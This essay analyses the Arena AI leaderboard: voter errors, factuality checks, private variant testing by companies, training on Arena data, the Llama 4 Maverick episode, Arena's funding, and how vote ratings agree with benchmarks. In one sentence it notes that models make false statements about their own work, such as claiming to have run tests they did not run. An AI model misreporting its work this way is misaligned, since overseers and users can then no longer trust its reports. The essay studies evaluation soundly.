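The fall among the leaders is to be expected when a ranking is combined with a nearly unrelated one, because few of the leaders in one will also lead the other. If a school ranked its pupils by running speed and then let a spelling test count for a quarter of the marks, most of the fastest runners would lose ground, but this would not mean that running is bad for spelling. Arena's correlation was slightly positive, which suggests that votes are a poor guide to which models are accurate, not that voters prefer inaccurate ones.

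Errors by the checkers might partly explain why that correlation is weak. Random errors make two measures look less related than they are, so the true relationship between preference and accuracy is probably somewhat stronger than Arena's figure. Systematic errors are more worrying. The checkers are AI systems that rely on the web, so they could repeat a popular mistake or accept a false claim that other models also tend to make. If they shared training data or habits with one company's models, they might treat those models leniently. Arena's adjustment makes the probabilities right on average, but they could still be too high for one company and too low for another. Arena argues that models increasingly check facts better than people do, but that wouldn't show that they are equally fair to every model.

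A model can also do well on factuality by making few claims. An answer whose only claim is true averages 100%, so it beats an answer with nine true claims and one false one, even if the longer answer is much more useful, and a model that makes no claims cannot lose. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* accepts that such an answer is "completely useless", and gives this as a reason not to rank models on factuality alone. The effect also complicates comparisons between companies, since OpenAI's models might gain because they get more facts right or because they make fewer and safer claims. Comparing models with similar numbers of claims per answer would help to separate the two. Caution can also be useful, since admitting ignorance is better than making something up.

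Factual accuracy is also only part of capability. Nearly a quarter of the text battles contained no claim to check. A program can fail to run without stating anything false about the world, and an accurate essay can miss the point of the question. Arena's checks also don't cover a model's false statements about its own work, such as saying it ran tests when it did not. A low factuality score is therefore good evidence of one particular weakness, but most of a model's abilities remain untested even if it scores high.

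Even with these reservations, the study is the most direct evidence that a model can get a high vote rating while making frequent factual errors. Factuality was at first an optional setting, so the ratings in the default table did not account for it.

### Errors that voters can and cannot see

Voters can see some mistakes at once, such as a 300-word answer to a request for 100 words, or a button that does nothing on a web page they asked for. One of LMArena's example prompts asks for a ten-word sentence in which each word is one letter longer than the last, and anyone can find that the reply fails by counting the letters. Another example is a cheerful account of James Dean's dog, with emojis and a list of books as sources. Voters can see that it is warm and looks researched, but they would have to find the books to learn whether the story is true.

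A mistake's effect on ratings depends on how many voters notice it. Suppose one answer is correct and the other contains an error but reads a little better. Suppose also that everyone who spots the error votes for the correct answer, as do 40% of those who miss it. If s is the share of voters who spot the error, the correct answer gets s + 0.4 × (1 − s) of the votes.

| Voters who spot the error | Votes for the correct answer | Equivalent rating difference |
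|---|---|---|
| 80% | 88% | 346 points ahead |
| 50% | 70% | 147 points ahead |
| 20% | 52% | 14 points ahead |
| 10% | 46% | 28 points behind |

Every row compares the same two answers, and only the voters' knowledge changes. The wrong answer wins when fewer than one voter in six spots the error, no matter how many people vote.

There are two reasons to expect the gap between appeal and correctness to widen as models take on harder work. People increasingly ask questions they could not have answered themselves, so fewer of them can spot an error. The remaining errors are also likely to be less obvious, because developers hear about obvious errors first and gain the most from fixing them.

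Most Showdown prompts needed no more than school or undergraduate knowledge, and on the easier ones, giving Claude models extra time to reason made little difference to how often they won. When both answers to an easy question are correct, voters can only choose between them on other grounds, such as clarity or length. Votes should therefore be most informative about correctness on questions that are hard enough for one model to get wrong but that the voter can still judge.

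Some difficult tasks are easy to check. Someone who can't write a program can still run it, and specialists who ask about their own field may catch mistakes that others would miss. The gap between what voters prefer and what is correct should be widest where they can't check the answer. Legal and government questions are a likely example, since Arena found that models' claims were least accurate there, and a tenant who asks about an eviction notice may not discover that a deadline was wrong until it has passed.

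## What model makers gain from dealing with the platform

Provider access gives an AI company private tests, users' prompts and records of votes, which help it learn what voters like. The company can use this information to choose or train the model it enters, and that model may then earn a higher rating. The access does not add points to a model that stays the same.

Much of what outsiders know about this comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh, Nan and colleagues, which first appeared in spring 2025 and in a later version at the NeurIPS conference that December. They compiled records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 companies and research groups. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena and competes with the companies they criticised. This gave them a motive to find unfairness, but also data that other critics lacked,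 including 43,729 battles that Arena had shared with Cohere and more than half a million prompts sent to Cohere's models. Arena also had a reputation to defend when it replied. The two sides' figures are closer on several points than their language suggests.

### Private tests before a release

In a private test, a company enters one or more variants of an unreleased model under code names such as "goose" or "phantom". Visitors vote on the answers as in any other battle, and Arena calculates a rating for each variant. The company then decides which one to release. Arena publishes results only for publicly available models, so readers don't see the ratings of the variants the company dropped.

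To find out who was testing private models, Singh and colleagues ran a program that opened 5,864 battles on the live site between January and March 2025 and asked the models who had made them. Arena discards such battles, so the questions should not have affected the ratings. On the main leaderboard, the researchers counted 27 private models from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for images, for a total of 43. The small company Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. Cohere had four on the main leaderboard, all entered for the researchers' own experiments.

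A model can misidentify itself. Some of the private models were Arena's own experimental routers, which pass each prompt on to another model, and most of these replied that they were ChatGPT. The researchers also failed to identify the makers of 14 models, so their counts are approximate. Arena contested much of the paper in its reply, but not the figure of 27. Meta was about to launch its Llama 4 models, so it was probably at its busiest during these three months.

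There are also indirect signs of earlier testing. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and a different Google model took the lead the next day. Singh and colleagues doubt that Google could have developed two leading models in a week, and infer that it was testing several at once. That is plausible, but Google could also have finished two separate projects at about the same time.

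Arena denied that it gave large companies special treatment. It said it had published its policy on testing unreleased models in March 2024, that any company could enter as many variants as the site had room for, and that large companies tested more because they developed more. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. But some of those nine belonged to the researchers' experiment, and Cohere had never entered a private variant before. In the same reply, Arena promised that a future policy would state that everyone could test multiple variants. The existing policy had evidently not made this clear, which would have put any companies that didn't know about the option at a disadvantage.

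### Luck and lasting gains

A company that publishes the best of several variants can gain in two ways. The chosen variant may have been lucky in its votes, in which case its rating will tend to fall as more people vote. Or voters may really prefer it to the others, and then the advantage lasts.

#### How much luck is worth

Suppose all the variants are equally good, so that only chance separates their ratings. For a model that has fought n battles against evenly matched opponents, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in its rating, is:

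standard error = (400 / ln 10) × (2 / √n) ≈ 347 / √n

After 3,000 votes, the standard error is about 6.3 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest score among 50 equally good variants will be, on average, 2.25 standard errors, or about 14 points, above their true score.

Singh and colleagues calculated 17.7 points for the same case, using an approximation that runs a little high with so few variants. Arena's simulation, which started from real votes, gave about 11. Arena's figure may be lower partly because ties add less noise than wins and losses. A lucky gain of either size could move a model a few places where scores are close, but it could not make an average model a leader.

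Cohere's two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, whose scores differed by 17 points, fit this account. The width of their confidence intervals suggests that each had about 1,000 votes, and two equal models with that many votes differ by about 12 points on average. Arena was therefore right to call the gap noise, but a company free to publish either score would have published the higher one. Choosing the higher of two such scores adds about 6 points on average.

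Arena also argued that this bias "quickly goes to zero" because new votes keep arriving. The bias does shrink, but not especially quickly if the old votes still count. Suppose a lucky variant enters the table 14 points too high after 3,000 votes. Another 2,000 votes, unaffected by the selection, would reduce the error to about 9 points, and reducing it to 3 would take 12,000 new votes in total. Arena could remove the bias at once by discarding the test votes and starting again. Its recalculation of Claude Fable 5's scores in July 2026 would have had this effect, whatever the reason for it.

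Until 2025, Arena listed a privately tested model once it had 2,000 votes, counting from the start of the test. The first published score could therefore be based entirely on the votes that had led the company to choose that variant. A company probably gets most of its publicity from a high ranking in the days after a launch, before new votes have much effect on the score.

#### When voters prefer one variant

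Near the end of development, a company usually has several candidate models, trained slightly differently and with different strengths. Singh and colleagues simulated this case and found that testing 20 variants raised the best expected score by about 50 points. An earlier version of the paper also gave a figure of about 100 points, which is the figure Arena criticized.

*Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note on the simulation, correctly objects that the gain depends entirely on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies that their ratings had a standard deviation of about 27 points, and outsiders don't know whether that is realistic for Meta or Google.

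In its other experiment, Cohere entered two final candidates for its model Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better than the other on different tests. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. Judging by the confidence intervals, two equal models would end up that far apart only about 3% of the time. Voters therefore probably did prefer the higher-scoring candidate, though one pair of models is limited evidence.

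The table separates luck from lasting gains, assuming 3,000 votes for each variant. A variant's true rating is the one it would reach with unlimited votes. In the last two columns, the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, a value Singh and colleagues use in one of their examples.

| Variants tested | Equal variants: gain from luck | Different variants: lasting gain | Different variants: gain from luck |
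|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 22 | 2 |
| 27 | 13 | 38 | 4 |
| 50 | 14 | 43 | 4 |

Luck matters less when the variants differ, because the highest-scoring one is then usually one that voters do prefer. The first few variants also bring most of the benefit. A company that tests five gets half the lasting gain of one that tests 50.

Arena and its critics were largely arguing about different kinds of gain. Arena calculated the gain from luck among equal variants and found it small. Singh and colleagues were more concerned with variants that differ, where the gain is several times larger and new votes do not remove it. Arena does not regard that gain as a fault. According to its note, "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job". If voters prefer the released variant to the ones the company dropped, its higher rating correctly reflects their preferences.

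Whether the released variant is also more capable depends on how closely appeal and capability are correlated among variants of the same model. With 27 variants, the one that voters like best will on average be almost two standard deviations above the mean in appeal. If the correlation is 0.5, it will on average be about one standard deviation above the mean in capability. If there is no correlation, the company's choice will be no better than random for capability, although its rating will still have gone up by 38 points. The correlation could even be negative if the variants differ mainly in how agreeable or expansive they are.

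Private testing also puts a strong model at a disadvantage if its maker enters it once and has no further dealings with Arena. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because the weaker family's maker published the best of several variants while the other company entered a single model. Based on the figures in the table, a company that picked one of its 27 variants at random would score 38 points lower than an equally good company that let Arena's voters choose, and would lose about 55% of battles against it. This exaggerates the handicap, because companies don't pick at random. They have their own tests and testers, and the more closely these agree with Arena's voters, the less a company gains from testing on the site.

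### Prompts and votes as training data

A company that runs its model on its own servers can record every prompt Arena sends it. If another firm hosts the model, the maker has to rely on public data or ask Arena for a share. Under Arena's early 2025 policy, a maker could request 20% of the battles involving its own models, including the users' votes. Companies therefore received far more prompts than votes.

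Singh and colleagues estimated how many user prompts each model maker received from Arena. Arena had collected about 3 million votes by then, and each battle sends a prompt to two models, so the models received about 6 million prompts in all. Google received an estimated 19.2% of these and OpenAI 20.4%, or about 1.2 million prompts each. Eighty-three open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, received 29.7% between them. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8%, 68 times the share of a group of leading academic and non-profit laboratories.

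These shares are rough because they come from published counts that appear to leave out battles with private models, so a company that tested heavily probably received more than its estimate. Cohere collected 5.9% of prompts with one variant on the site and 19.4% with three. The estimates also predate Arena's recent growth and its current rules on choosing models for battles, so the shares may be quite different now, and the number of prompts is much larger.

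Arena objected to a statement that open-source models accounted for only 8.8%, and gave its own figure of 40.9% for open models. The two sides used different definitions, and the lower figure left out models such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, which anyone can download but only under restrictive licences. In their December 2025 slides, Singh and colleagues put the share of proprietary companies at 61.4%, which leaves 38.6% for open models of every kind, close to Arena's figure.

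#### Why old prompts are useful

The more often users repeat questions, the more last month's prompts help a model maker prepare for next month's battles. Singh and colleagues measured this repetition in 197,217 single-question conversations that reached Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. On average, about a fifth of a month's prompts were copies or near-copies of others in the collection, peaking at 26.5% in March. Of the prompts sent in December, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% including near-copies.

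Most prompts were therefore still new, so memorising answers would not help a company much. Learning what kinds of questions people ask is probably more useful. A company could use Arena's prompts to decide how much mathematics or Russian to include in its training, or write artificial examples in the same style. Arena's users favour some subjects over others. One released set of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about Star Trek and none that mentioned Chaucer. The site also limited prompts to 12,000 characters at the time, which ruled out questions about long documents.

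#### The training experiment

To measure how useful such data might be, Singh and colleagues gave three copies of a small Cohere model the same amount of training. Arena conversations made up none of the first copy's training data, 30% of the second's and 70% of the third's. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual examples.

They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts that Arena's developers selected from the site. An AI judge, GPT-4o, compared each answer with one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

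| Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Correct answers on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while the examination results fell slightly. The researchers consider this gain a minimum because they did not try to find the best mixture, and large companies probably have five to ten times as much Arena data.

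Arena replied that this was not a result about Arena, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions with an AI judge and no human votes. That is a fair objection to the figure of 112%, and the later version of the paper attributes the gain to ArenaHard. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its ranking of models has a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation comes from comparing ordinary models. It might be weaker for models trained specifically on Arena's conversations, just as the number of books in a house may no longer predict a child's reading ability if parents buy books only to fill the shelves.

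The evidence that the gain was specific to Arena is also thin. Exams such as MMLU mostly test knowledge that a model picks up earlier in its training, so brief training on conversations would hardly change the result, even if it made the model more useful. A test of writing or everyday advice, with questions from outside Arena, would have been more informative. The cause of the gain is also uncertain. This kind of training needs an answer for each prompt, and if the answers came from stronger models in the same battles, the copies may have improved partly by imitating those models. The experiment is still reasonable evidence that a company can do much better on Arena-like questions after training on Arena's data, but it doesn't show how many points an actual Arena rating would rise.

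Arena's broader reply, quoted by The Decoder, was that if testing and data help models to suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". People who use a chat model for conversation may well agree. People who use the leaderboard to find the most capable model have more reason to worry, because two equally capable models could get different ratings if only one had been trained on a million of the voters' own questions.

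### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, in early April 2025. Its launch announcement, which Willison reproduces, advertised Maverick's value for money by citing a leaderboard score of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version". That score ranked second and came after the 27 private tests that Singh and colleagues counted. The experimental version was not the version of Maverick that people could download.

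According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, several testers soon found that Maverick did much worse on other platforms than on Arena, even with the instructions that Meta recommended. With style control on, the experimental version dropped from second place to fifth.

Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles so that people could read the winning answers. In the statement reproduced by Willison (2025), it criticised Meta for not making the customisation clearer and said that Meta's interpretation of Arena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena then added the downloadable Maverick to the site. Techedt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that it came 32nd, below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Most of the models above it had been available for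 some time.

| Version of Maverick | Rank |
|---|---|
| Experimental, ordinary ratings | 2nd |
| Experimental, with style control | 5th |
| Downloadable | 32nd |

This is the clearest known case of a company gaining from customising a model for Arena's voters. The 30-place difference exaggerates the change in rating, because many models in that part of the table had similar ratings, but luck could not plausibly account for it. Length and formatting, as style control measures them, explain only three of the places. Tone may explain some of the others, since the experimental version also lost ground when LMArena adjusted for emojis and sentiment.

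The two versions may also have differed in capability, and their ranks alone cannot show by how much. But Meta gave developers the other version, which would be strange if the experimental one had been better at everything. Outsiders also cannot tell how much Meta gained by picking the best of its 27 variants and how much by training them to please voters.

Arena promised to change its leaderboard policies to prevent similar confusion, and decided to score only the unmodified version of Maverick from then on. This addresses the plainly misleading part of the affair, which was that readers saw a rating for a model they could not get. It would not stop a company from tuning a model for voters and then releasing it to everyone. If Meta had done that, it could have kept second place, and its customers would have received the chattier model.

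### Arena's customers and investors

Arena had no commercial product when these disputes took place. It launched its first, AI Evaluations, in September 2025. The service gives AI companies and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform, based on the conversations and votes of Arena's users. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that the service was earning at a rate of $30 million a year by December and $100 million a year by June 2026. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, acknowledged that customers pay for what they use rather than subscribing. Revenue could therefore fall quickly if they tested less.

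Investors have put a high value on this business:

| Date | Amount raised | Valuation | Lead investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | about $600 million | Andreessen Horowitz, UC Investments |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | Felicis, UC Investments |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | Lightspeed, Khosla Ventures |

The details of the first round come from Sacra. The valuation for that round is an estimate based on LMArena's (2026) statement that the January valuation was nearly three times as high. UC Investments manages money for the University of California, where the project began. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) lists the backers of the October round, who also include the investment arms of Salesforce and Dell.

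A summary of the TechCrunch podcast episode *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* mentions backing from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. None of the three is among the investors named for the January and October rounds, so they probably pay Arena for evaluations rather than own shares in it. Arena confirms that it works with AI laboratories, but published accounts of its revenue do not break it down by customer.

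#### Whether this is a conflict of interest

To extend the earlier example, suppose the website that publishes plumbers' star ratings also sells plumbers a report on what their customers liked. Plumbers who buy it may learn to do better work, but they may also learn that customers give an extra star to anyone who takes off their shoes at the door.

Arena's income depends on companies that want to rank highly, and because they pay by use, it earns more when they run more evaluations. This gives Arena a reason to keep them happy and to avoid rules that would discourage testing. Angelopoulos told TechCrunch that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Scale AI, Surge and Mercor, which supply AI companies with human judgements for improving their models. Customers therefore seem to buy Arena's data at least partly to make models that people will prefer, and votes from the same people then determine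 the models' public ratings. Laboratories that cannot afford the service do not get this data.

There are also good reasons to doubt that Arena would sell places in its table. Its customers compete with one another, and a company that suspected a rival of buying points would have strong reason to complain. The ranking attracts customers to the paid service, so a scandal could damage both. Voters don't know which model they are judging, and Arena has published the formula that turns their votes into ratings. Arena has also embarrassed large companies, for example by publishing Maverick's battles and by reporting that most of the models voters liked best lost points when factual accuracy counted. No published criticism documents a case in which Arena changed a score in return for payment.

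Singh and colleagues collected their evidence months before AI Evaluations existed, so the unequal access they found cannot be explained by Arena's wish to please paying customers. Large companies had more models to test and knew that they could test them. But payment has since added a commercial motive to an arrangement that was already unequal.

Competition between customers strongly protects against favouritism towards any one of them, but does much less to prevent rules that suit them all. OpenAI would object if Arena favoured Google, but neither would have much reason to object to unlimited private testing, or to a ranking that rewards the kind of appeal both have learned to produce. Small laboratories and readers looking for the most capable model, who are not paying customers, lose from such rules.

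When Arena announced its October funding, it argued that the world needed a neutral third party to check how AI behaves in real use, according to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Outsiders cannot confirm Arena's neutrality from the data it publishes.

### What Arena has changed

Singh and colleagues recommended five reforms. Arena's response, in its 2025 reply and its later policies, has been uneven:

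| Recommended reform | Arena's response |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all tested variants, and let no company withdraw one | Not accepted; Arena's reply says it publishes results only for publicly available models |
| Set a strict, public limit on private variants for each company | Not accepted; the reply says companies may test as many as capacity allows |
| Set clear rules for retiring models, and retire open and proprietary ones in proportion | Partly adopted; Arena now keeps a public list of retired models |
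| Choose models for battles more fairly | Partly adopted; public models typically have equal chances, with extra battles for new and leading ones |
| Disclose all tested models, retirements and sampling rates | Partly adopted; Arena has published retirements and past ratings, but its reply did not promise a list of private tests |

Arena has changed most in how it retires and samples models, which affects the ratings modestly. Its current policy still allows private testing, which can affect them more.

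Arena proposed a warning label instead of a limit. If a company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, Arena would mark the released model's score as provisional until it had collected 2,000 new votes. The new votes would only partly correct for luck, since a model that started with 3,000 votes and a score 14 points too high would still be about 9 points too high when the label came off. They would not remove the lasting gain from choosing the variant that voters like best, which Arena considers legitimate. A company that tested exactly 10 variants would avoid the label, although it could expect a lasting gain of about 29 points on the assumptions above.

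A limit on variants would have drawbacks too. Companies could get round it by testing on a rival service or with their own panels, and small laboratories without panels might miss Arena's free feedback most. Disclosure would have fewer drawbacks. If Arena published the number of private variants beside each rating, readers could adjust for selection themselves, and companies could still test as much as they liked. Companies might dislike revealing that number, and those that test the most variants are likely to be among the heaviest users of Arena's services.

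## How far vote ratings agree with other measures of capability

Arena's voters can usually tell a strong model from a much weaker one. Early evidence came in 2024 from the site's own developers, Chiang and colleagues. They randomly picked 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the best models available, and the much smaller Llama 2 13B, and others between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Two experts, both graduate students at Berkeley, judged the same pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which. The experts checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

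| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Crowd's agreement with each expert | Experts' agreement with each other | GPT-4 Turbo's win rate, crowd | GPT-4 Turbo's win rate, each expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 72.8%, 77.8% | 89.8% | 81.2% | 89.4%, 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.8%, 83.1% | 79.4% | 76.3% | 82.5%, 89.4% |

Chiang and colleagues took the agreement rates as evidence that the votes were of decent quality. They blamed most of the crowd's extra disagreement on users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

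Much of the agreement could be due to chance, because the crowd and the experts all chose GPT-4 Turbo most of the time. In battles against Llama 2 13B, the crowd chose it 81.2% of the time and the first expert 89.4%. Random votes at those rates would agree about 75% of the time (0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106), and the actual figure was 72.8%. The crowd's other three agreement rates are 5 to 12 points above chance. These chance figures ignore ties, which would lower them, so the crowd probably did somewhat better than the comparison suggests. The study is good evidence that voters can pick the better of two very different models, but weak evidence that a typical vote goes to the better answer.

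The crowd also understated the difference between the models. The better model's win rate against Llama 2 13B in the crowd's votes is equivalent to a lead of about 250 points on Arena's scale, compared with 330 and 370 points in the experts' votes. Missed errors would have this effect, since a voter who misses one may not vote for the better model.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, later tested whether votes keep the same meaning over time, using 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models that had not changed. Within a given pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs with many votes in both years, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual voters, tracked by network address, became harder to please, so newcomers alone cannot explain the change.

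When voters picked a winner, the stronger model's share of those votes showed no trend in 2024. A site that asked for marks out of ten would probably have recorded falling scores for models that had not changed, so Arena's choice to use comparisons looks sound. Voters could still be making the same mistakes every month, and detecting that would require an outside measure.

### Tests with checkable answers

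Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, had ten AI agents each train a chat model from the same base model, which had not yet been trained to hold a conversation. After six days, the researchers scored the ten models on 20 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. They also ran a voting site, separate from Arena, for the public and for visitors to a research conference. They calculated ratings from 795 votes, using Arena's formula and style control.

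| Test | Size | Rank correlation with vote ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Typical progress | 12 benchmarks | 0.73 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 288 steps | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 198 questions | 0.77 |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 30 problems | 0.10 |
| HMMT February 2026 (competition mathematics) | 33 problems | −0.30 |

Progress is how far a model's score had moved from the base model's towards that of NVIDIA Instruct, the finished version by the base model's maker. The correlation of 0.73 equals the median correlation that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found between pairs of 17 benchmarks. By this measure, votes agree with benchmarks about as well as benchmarks agree with one another. But with only ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. Votes may also agree less well with measures of particular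 skills, since Arena found only a weak link between preference and factual accuracy.

The model with the best AIME score came eighth in the vote. Visitors probably asked few competition problems, so their votes would rarely reflect skill at them. Both mathematics tests are also short, so one lucky answer raises a score by about three percentage points. With ten models, neither result rules out a modest positive relationship between votes and mathematical ability.

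The closest match, at 0.95, was with WildBench, in which an AI judge marks answers to ordinary users' requests. This is weaker support for the votes than it appears, because an AI judge may share people's tastes, such as a preference for longer answers. Voters on this site chose the longer answer in 72% of the battles that had a winner. AI judges also don't always match human voters this closely. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) found an average correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.48 between AI judges' rankings and Arena's text ratings, which means the two rankings put about 74% of pairs of models in the same order.

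#### When a rating rises

Even if vote ratings and benchmark scores correlate across models at one time, a model that rises in the ratings may not have become more capable. RSI Arena tested this by giving each AI agent the votes on its own model and three more days to improve it, then running a second round of voting. Eight of the ten models did better against NVIDIA Instruct in the second round, and the median gain across all ten was 28 points. On the benchmarks, the median gain was only 2% of the distance between the base model and NVIDIA Instruct. The correlation between the change in a model's vote result and the change in its benchmark result was −0.19, so models that gained more in the vote did not tend to gain more on the benchmarks.

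The model that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had trained gained the most in the vote ratings. It rose from 207 points behind NVIDIA Instruct to 35 behind, while its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. These ratings already include style control, and a 61-token answer is only two or three sentences, which is too short for many requests. The longer answers may therefore have been a real improvement that the benchmarks could not detect.

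Another disagreement came mostly from how the benchmarks were scored. The model that MiniMax M3.1 Flash trained lost 18 points of progress, mainly because many of its answers no longer ended in the format the scoring software could read.

### Why agreement weakens among the leaders

Suppose a vote rating is the sum of two parts, one that comes from capability and one from appeal that has nothing to do with capability. If the two parts are independent, the correlation between rating and capability is:

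correlation = C / √(C² + A²)

C is the standard deviation of the capability part among the models compared, and A is that of the appeal part. In the table, A stays at 48 points while C falls, so the models become more alike in capability. The last column assumes that both parts are normally distributed.

| Spread in capability (C) | Correlation | Chance that the higher-rated of two models is more capable |
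|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 0.90 | 86% |
| 50 points | 0.72 | 76% |
| 25 points | 0.46 | 65% |
| 10 points | 0.20 | 57% |

Comparing models from several years is like the first row. A buyer's choice among this month's leaders is probably closer to the last two rows, where the rating is only slightly better than chance. The numbers are invented, but the same pattern appears in real data.

Ramaswamy, Demeure and Rrapaj (2025), in *Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores*, asked 24 models to judge other models' answers and measured how consistently each judge favoured the same model in a pairing. This consistency correlated at 0.91 with the judges' own Arena ratings, which ranged from 1,008 to 1,315. The correlation was 0.74 within the weakest group of models, 0.76 within the middle group and 0.12 within the strongest, though the last figure is imprecise because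 that group was small. Consistency is also, at best, an indirect sign of capability.

Epoch AI gives a similar warning about benchmarks, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Sample choice also mattered for the RG Score, which correlated with citations among Nobel laureates but not among the outliers. A correlation therefore means little unless its source reports which models it covers and how far apart they are.

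### Agents that use a computer

Letting people vote on completed work is a more demanding test. For *Computer Agent Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a site, separate from Arena, to compare AI agents that operate a computer. A user sets up a desktop and gives a task, such as posting a CV to a Slack channel. Two unnamed agents attempt it on identical machines. The user watches recordings of both, votes for one, and marks each attempt correct or incorrect. After filtering, the researchers had 2,201 votes on 12 agents. Most of the site's 1,058 users were paid participants.

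| Agent | Vote rating | Attempts that users marked correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,167 | 52.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,140 | 52.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 1,092 | 49.9% |
| Operator | 1,064 | 37.4% |
| CoAct-1 | 1,043 | 41.8% |
| OpenCUA | 1,023 | 38.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1,023 | 35.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1,002 | 34.3% |
| o4-mini | 895 | 15.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 895 | 15.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 837 | 8.6% |
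| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 829 | 11.8% |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.98. It is still 0.92 among the top eight agents, but about 0.55 among the five from Operator to GPT-5, whose ratings lie within 62 points of one another. Voters clearly rewarded success, but part of the correlation arises because the same people supplied both columns. Someone who likes an agent's manner may be more likely to call its work correct.

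When both agents succeeded, users did not consistently favour the faster one or the one that took fewer steps. Agents that asked the user one or two questions won more often than agents that asked none or many. Users sometimes preferred an agent that had failed after making sensible progress.

#### Where votes and benchmarks disagreed

Wang and colleagues report "striking ranking reversals" between their votes and fixed benchmarks. This table ranks five of the agents against one another. The vote ranks follow the ratings above, although one of the paper's charts puts Operator ahead of UI-TARS-1.5.

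| Agent | Votes | OSWorld | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Operator | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Two adjacent models swap places on OSWorld, a set of automatically scored desktop tasks, and the rest of the order is unchanged. The reversals are larger on the other two benchmarks, which test web browsing.

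Operator beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet on both browsing benchmarks but lost to it in the vote. The voters were probably right about everyday computer tasks. Users marked 37% of Operator's attempts correct and 52% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Operator may still have been better at browsing, which is what the benchmarks measured.

UI-TARS-1.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about equally often, so the 48-point gap between their ratings probably reflects how they carried out the tasks more than how capable they were. The choice of tasks also affected the rankings. When the researchers split 1,000 users' tasks by their similarity to OSWorld's, UI-TARS-1.5 ranked higher on the similar ones. The votes and the benchmark may therefore each have been accurate for their own tasks.

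CoAct-1, which can write code and call other programs as well as click and type, solved 60.1% of the tasks on OSWorld-Verified, a state-of-the-art result when its developers reported it. Users of Computer Agent Arena ranked it fifth, lower than its benchmark result suggested. It was competitive on technical work such as debugging, but it often chose the wrong tool for ordinary tasks.

Voters may have been a little unfair to CoAct-1 too, because they watched a recording of the screen that did not show what its other tools were doing. Wang and colleagues mention errors that this hid from users, but it could also have hidden useful work. CoAct-1 had only 110 votes, so its rating is uncertain.

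Automatic scoring also makes mistakes. Qian (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, checked 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In most of these cases the scoring software had missed a success, and in the rest the task was broken. Such errors lower an agent's score, so they cannot explain why CoAct-1 did better on a benchmark than with users.

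Checking only the final result may sometimes produce scores that are too high. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 smaller goals. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this version and 83.4% on OSWorld, although the two percentages may not measure quite the same thing.

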